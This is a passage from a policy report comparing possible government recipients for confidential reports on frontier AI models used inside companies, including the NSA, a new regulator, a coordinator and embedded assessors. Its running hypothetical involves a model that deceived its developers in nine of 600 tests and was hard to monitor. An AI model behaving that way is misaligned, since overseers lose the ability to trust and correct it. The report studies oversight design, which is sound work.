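The NSA might want to keep any software flaws described in the reports secret so that it could use them itself. It breaks into foreign computers, sometimes through flaws that the manufacturer does not know about. For years it used a flaw in Microsoft Windows without telling the company, and others then obtained the NSA's tool for exploiting it. Microsoft released a repair in March 2017, but many organisations had not installed it by May, when malware called WannaCry used the same flaw to lock more than 200,000 computers, including many in British hospitals.

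Several agencies take part in the government's formal process for deciding when to tell a manufacturer about a flaw, but the NSA serves as the secretariat. If the NSA received the hypothetical report, it would have to weigh hospitals' safety against its interest in spying on foreign governments that use the same program. A law could reduce this conflict by requiring that manufacturers be told within a few days about flaws found by AI models, and that someone outside the NSA approve any exception.

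### A new regulator

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in June 2026 that AI should be regulated like aircraft. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's bill analysis, *SB 813* (2026), quotes passages in which he proposes that qualified outsiders test every model above a computing threshold for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. Under his proposal, the government could block or reverse the release of a model that failed.

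A regulator with power only over releases could not act on the model in the invented report, because its developer does not plan to release it. But a legislature could also give a new regulator powers over internal use. The regulator could then demand the logs, send an inspector and restrict the model to supervised work until the company explained the nine tests. It could also be free of any duty to promote AI. According to California's Legislative Analyst's Office, a ballot measure proposed in the state would create such a body, an independent commission with authority over frontier AI companies.

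One objection to a new regulator is that it would take a long time to set up. A legislature has to pass the law, and the agency then has to hire scarce experts and write its rules. New York's act became law in December 2025, but the office it creates does not start work until January 2027, even though that office has narrower powers than the regulator proposed here. The delay is a good reason to make an interim arrangement, but not to abandon the idea of a new regulator, because the reports will probably matter more in two years than they do now.

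Another objection is that companies may come to dominate their regulator. The June 2026 draft of SB 813 would have created a seven-member commission to write standards for AI auditors, with two seats reserved for businesses that develop or deploy AI. The other five could outvote these two members, but the two may be the only ones who know how the technology works inside a company. Employing its own experts would protect a regulator better than rules about who gets a seat.

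Legal independence can also fail. NRC commissioners serve fixed terms, but President Trump dismissed one in June 2025. Regulators who can lose their jobs over an unpopular decision may hesitate to stop a leading company's most valuable model.

### Reporting to a body that cannot punish

In December 1974 a TWA airliner approaching Washington's Dulles airport flew into a mountain in Virginia, killing all 92 people on board. The crew had misunderstood an air traffic controller's clearance and descended too early. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had nearly made the same mistake. United warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA.

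The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asked pilots to report their near misses. Pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could take away their licences, so in 1976 NASA, which does not regulate airlines, began receiving the reports instead.

A pilot who descends too low can send a report to NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System. At least two analysts read it, and they may phone the pilot for details. NASA then removes anything that would identify the pilot. The FAA cannot use the report to punish anyone unless it concerns an accident or a crime. If the FAA learns of the mistake another way, it normally waives the penalty as long as the pilot did not break the rule deliberately and reported within ten days. NASA cannot ground an aircraft, but it sends warnings to the people who can. The system has received more than two million reports, and NASA says it has never revealed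 a reporter's identity.

Staff at AI companies have no equivalent. Suppose an engineer forgets to switch the monitoring software back on after a test and notices a week later. In California the engineer can take serious concerns to the Attorney General, but it would be uncomfortable to admit a mistake to someone who is suing OpenAI. O'Brien and colleagues want a separate channel for company employees, staffed by people who know enough about AI to recognise an important report. If that office also promised the protection NASA does, it might hear about mistakes that would never appear in a quarterly summary.

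NASA's method suits reports of individuals' mistakes better than reports from companies. A report without a name is hard to trace among hundreds of thousands of American pilots, but it would be easier to trace among the few large AI developers. Reports to NASA are also voluntary, so nobody can use them to count how often something goes wrong. Airlines must therefore also report accidents to a different body, the National Transportation Safety Board. An internal-use report is compulsory and comes from a named company, so there has to be a penalty for lying in it, but the officials who read the report don't have to be the ones who impose the penalty.

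### A coordinator and specialist agencies

O'Brien and colleagues borrowed their design from cybersecurity. There, someone who finds a flaw can report it to a coordinator, who makes sure the manufacturer can fix it before the public finds out. In their version, developers, outside testers and company employees send evidence of dangerous capabilities to a single government office. That office sorts the reports and passes the important ones to working groups, one for each kind of danger. A federal agency leads each group, which can also include companies and outside experts. The Department of Energy might lead the group on nuclear weapons. Reports of a threat to hundreds or thousands of lives would go to the president and the National Security Council.

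With a central office, people know where to send a report, and every company can use the same form. A standing group also saves agencies from having to work out whom to involve each time. Several experts whom O'Brien and colleagues interviewed added that small improvements in a model can build up unnoticed, so someone should follow the reports continuously. An office that reads every quarterly report from a developer would be well placed to do this.

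O'Brien and colleagues expected the office to need about 15 people and $8 million a year to handle 100 to 1,000 reports. If each person spent 1,600 hours a year on reports, the office would have 24 to 240 hours for each one. That is plenty of time to sort them and, if there are closer to 100, to ask some hard questions.

They wanted the coordinator to have technical expertise, impartiality, strong security and the trust of both companies and agencies, and they compared four possible homes for it:

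| Possible home | Its main advantage | Its main problem for these reports |
|---|---|---|
| Bureau of Industry and Security (Commerce Department) | It enforces export controls and received the reports ordered in 2023 | Its department promotes American AI exports |
| CAISI, then called the US AI Safety Institute (Commerce Department) | It understands AI models | It supports the adoption of American AI |
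| CISA (Department of Homeland Security) | It already passes cyber warnings to companies and agencies | It has less experience with models that misbehave |
| An office in the Department of Energy | It can use the national laboratories | Its department is a partner of the AI companies |

The advantages come from O'Brien and colleagues, who concluded that no body was an obvious choice to receive the reports. CISA looks best on independence alone, because its job is to defend computers and infrastructure. It would handle the 14 flaws well. But hackers have already broken into one of its portals for confidential reports, and its hacking experts might see the nine tests as a minor software fault.

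The nine tests would be a problem wherever the coordinator is housed, because no existing agency is responsible for AI models that deceive their developers. O'Brien and colleagues recognised this gap and suggested that the coordinator track such risks itself until it finds a suitable agency. About half the subject matter of internal-use reports falls into this gap. A coordinator that only forwarded reports would have nowhere to send the most unusual ones, so it needs its own experts on model behaviour.

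The original proposal would also have the coordinator collect only the information it needs to sort a report. This protects secrets, but it would not work for a safety case. The weakest point may be in an appendix, so the coordinator would have to read the full argument about the model's behaviour. Most of the annex on insiders could stay at the company, and the coordinator could examine it there.

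### Assessors inside the companies

Some of the best-informed readers of internal documents now work for non-profits. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (September 2026) argued that tests on a finished model could not have caught problems like the Hugging Face break-in, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which tests whether models scheme against their developers, wanted outside evaluators to have the same access as employees. Anthropic and OpenAI had promised something similar after the break-in.

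#### Anthropic

Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had begun receiving employee-like access. Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) reported that the team has six members and that Anthropic cannot veto what they publish. Anthropic can, however, require them to remove certain sensitive information.

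The first long report came out three weeks later. METR's staff had spent more than eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about 15 employees and taken no payment, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They concluded that Anthropic's models were probably improving about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses at the top that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

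Anthropic said the cuts were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That is a reasonable aim, and METR was free to publish its main conclusions and describe what was missing, but readers still have to take the conclusions largely on trust. In METR's exercise with four companies earlier in the year, by contrast, the cuts removed almost nothing that mattered to its findings. Assessors will probably be able to publish less of what they see as they get closer to a company's most valuable research.

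This is a strong argument for giving the reports to a government body in confidence. An official could read the missing evidence and check whether it supports METR's conclusion, without helping Anthropic's competitors. A law that only required outside assessments might not achieve this. The law Anthropic proposed in June would give evaluators the company's unredacted risk report but still bar them from disclosing confidential details such as a model's size or cost.

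#### OpenAI

On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, on terms that differ between the groups. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying OpenAI's models in training, in tests and in internal use. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not just because a finding is unwelcome. Under terms quoted in Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Apollo cannot publish what an OpenAI employee says unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

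Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* sets out tighter limits. For six weeks from early December, Transluce staff can study a handful of models, including at least one used only internally, but they cannot publish any results about internal-only models. The full findings go to the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Transluce can also complain to that committee about disagreements with OpenAI over access or cuts.

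If Transluce's staff discovered the nine tests in the invented report, the public would therefore learn nothing about them. The committee would learn about them and might act quickly, because it sits above the company's management. It would be useful for the committee to read reports early, but it would be a poor final reader because it belongs to the organisation whose model is in question.

Critics say OpenAI has not kept its promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, told NPR (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026) that only two of the groups seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that there are no standards yet for such assessments and that it expects to make the assessments deeper over time. Mowshowitz was glad that OpenAI would voluntarily admit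 credible groups at all, but agreed that their access falls well short of what the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, had pledged.

#### Whether assessors can replace a government recipient

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to AI companies, and because Anthropic could take away any authority it has. Goodfire has a different kind of tie, since OpenAI reportedly considered buying it for more than $5 billion.

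These are good reasons not to treat the assessors as regulators, but their access is still useful, because an assessor who reads the raw logs will learn more than an official who reads a summary. The assessors would be much more useful to the government if a law gave them a right of access that the company cannot withdraw and required them to send their unredacted findings to the body that receives the company's own reports. An official could then compare the two accounts.

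### California's independent verifiers

SB 813, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, could help supply such assessors in California. Sen. Jerry McNerney, who wrote the act, says the independent verification organisations in its framework will have to show that they have the right expertise, use credible methods and are independent of the companies they assess. The June draft treated these organisations as a higher class of auditor, able to judge whether a model goes well beyond the legal minimum, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection.

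The framework is voluntary, so the developer in the invented report could ignore it. The state's November recommendations would make outside oversight compulsory.

The Government Operations Agency runs the framework. It also oversees the departments that handle much of the state's purchasing and technology, so it has a mild version of the buyer's conflict. That conflict matters less for licensing verifiers than it would for judging reports. But if the agency had to suspend a verifier for being too lenient with one of the state's own suppliers, it would be better for someone else to decide.

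Verifiers could make up for much of Cal OES's lack of expertise. A verifier could read the logs of the nine tests and write two pages that an official without a technical background could follow. Officials should choose the verifier, as the November report suggests they do for auditors.

### The invented report in different hands

The table gives a judgement of how well each candidate would handle the invented report under its current rules or the main proposal for it.

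| | Understand | Protect | Share | Act | Independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cal OES** | The flaws, perhaps; the deception, probably not | Strict rules, but an online portal | Doubtful for summaries | Can only ask questions | Mostly |
| **CAISI** | Yes, with few staff | Fairly well | Easily within the federal government | No | Promotes American AI |
| **NSA** | The flaws, very well; the deception, less certain | Best of the candidates | Difficult if classified | No power over the company | Uses AI and may want to keep flaws |
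| **New regulator** | Only after hiring | Depends on the law | Depends on the law | Can demand, inspect and restrict | Yes, if well designed |
| **Coordinator** | Yes, if it has its own experts on models | More copies to protect | Its main purpose | Through other agencies | Depends on its home |
| **Embedded assessors** | Best of the candidates | Well, since little leaves the company | Only what the company allows | No | Rely on the company for access |

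A new regulator and a coordinator could complement each other. The regulator has the powers that the coordinator lacks, and the coordinator could start work sooner because it needs fewer people and no rulebook for the industry.

### One recipient or several

With a single recipient, a company sends its report to one office that reads it, judges it and acts on it. With a split design, one office receives the report, and others handle the parts they know best. For the invented report, the split design might work as follows:

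1. The intake office reads the whole report. It then moves the report offline.
2. Within three days, it sends a description of the 14 flaws to CISA and the manufacturer, without the developer's name.
3. Its experts on model behaviour ask the developer for the logs of the nine tests, and whether the monitors have ever failed during ordinary work.
4. If the answers are poor, it refers the case to a regulator that can demand the logs or restrict the model.

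CISA never learns about the nine tests, and the annex on insiders never leaves the intake office.

#### Objections to a single recipient

A single office can make a mistake that nobody else can correct. If its one expert on deception decides that 9 tests out of 600 is a low rate, nobody else reviews that decision. An outside panel could reduce this risk by rereading a random sample of reports each year. Supporters of a single recipient can fairly reply that a split design also depends on whoever reads the report first.

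Companies may also be more guarded in reports to a single recipient that can punish them. They generally keep reporting to powerful regulators, but some have hidden bad news when an expensive decision was close. Assigning reading and enforcement to different staff within one agency would help a little. Assigning them to different agencies would help more, because a company could see that the people asking technical questions were not preparing a lawsuit.

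A single office would also be an attractive target for thieves, though less of a risk than three state offices with nearly identical copies.

#### Objections to a split design

The most serious danger of splitting a report is that no recipient sees all of it. If CISA received only the part about flaws and a model expert only the part about deception, neither would know that the same model was both a skilled hacker and hard to monitor. O'Brien and colleagues' central office could prevent this, but only if its staff read each report in full before dividing it and then keep following the case.

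Splitting up a report can also cause delay. The chemical-security programme passed plans from one specialist to the next until thousands of plans were waiting for the last specialist. An AI office should send out all the parts of a report at the same time and act on each answer as it arrives.

Each agency may assume that another is dealing with the problem. The intake office should therefore remain responsible for a report until a named official at another agency accepts it in writing. This would be a nuisance for routine matters, so the rule could apply only to reports the office has marked as serious.

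More readers make a leak more likely, but most readers need only an excerpt. The manufacturer needs to know where the flaws are and how to reproduce them, but not that an AI model found them or which one did.

The hardest objection to answer is that a national version would need an act of Congress. The president could create an intake office by order, but reporting would be voluntary, and the companies with the most to hide would not report. The states could build a smaller version sooner. California, New York and Illinois already receive nearly the same summaries, so they could pay for one team of experts to read them and agree on which federal officials to call. California and Illinois would probably have to amend their need-to-know rules first, to make clear that a shared reviewer needs to see the reports. The team could tell a state that the nine tests were serious, but in California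 it would still have no power to make the developer hand over the logs.
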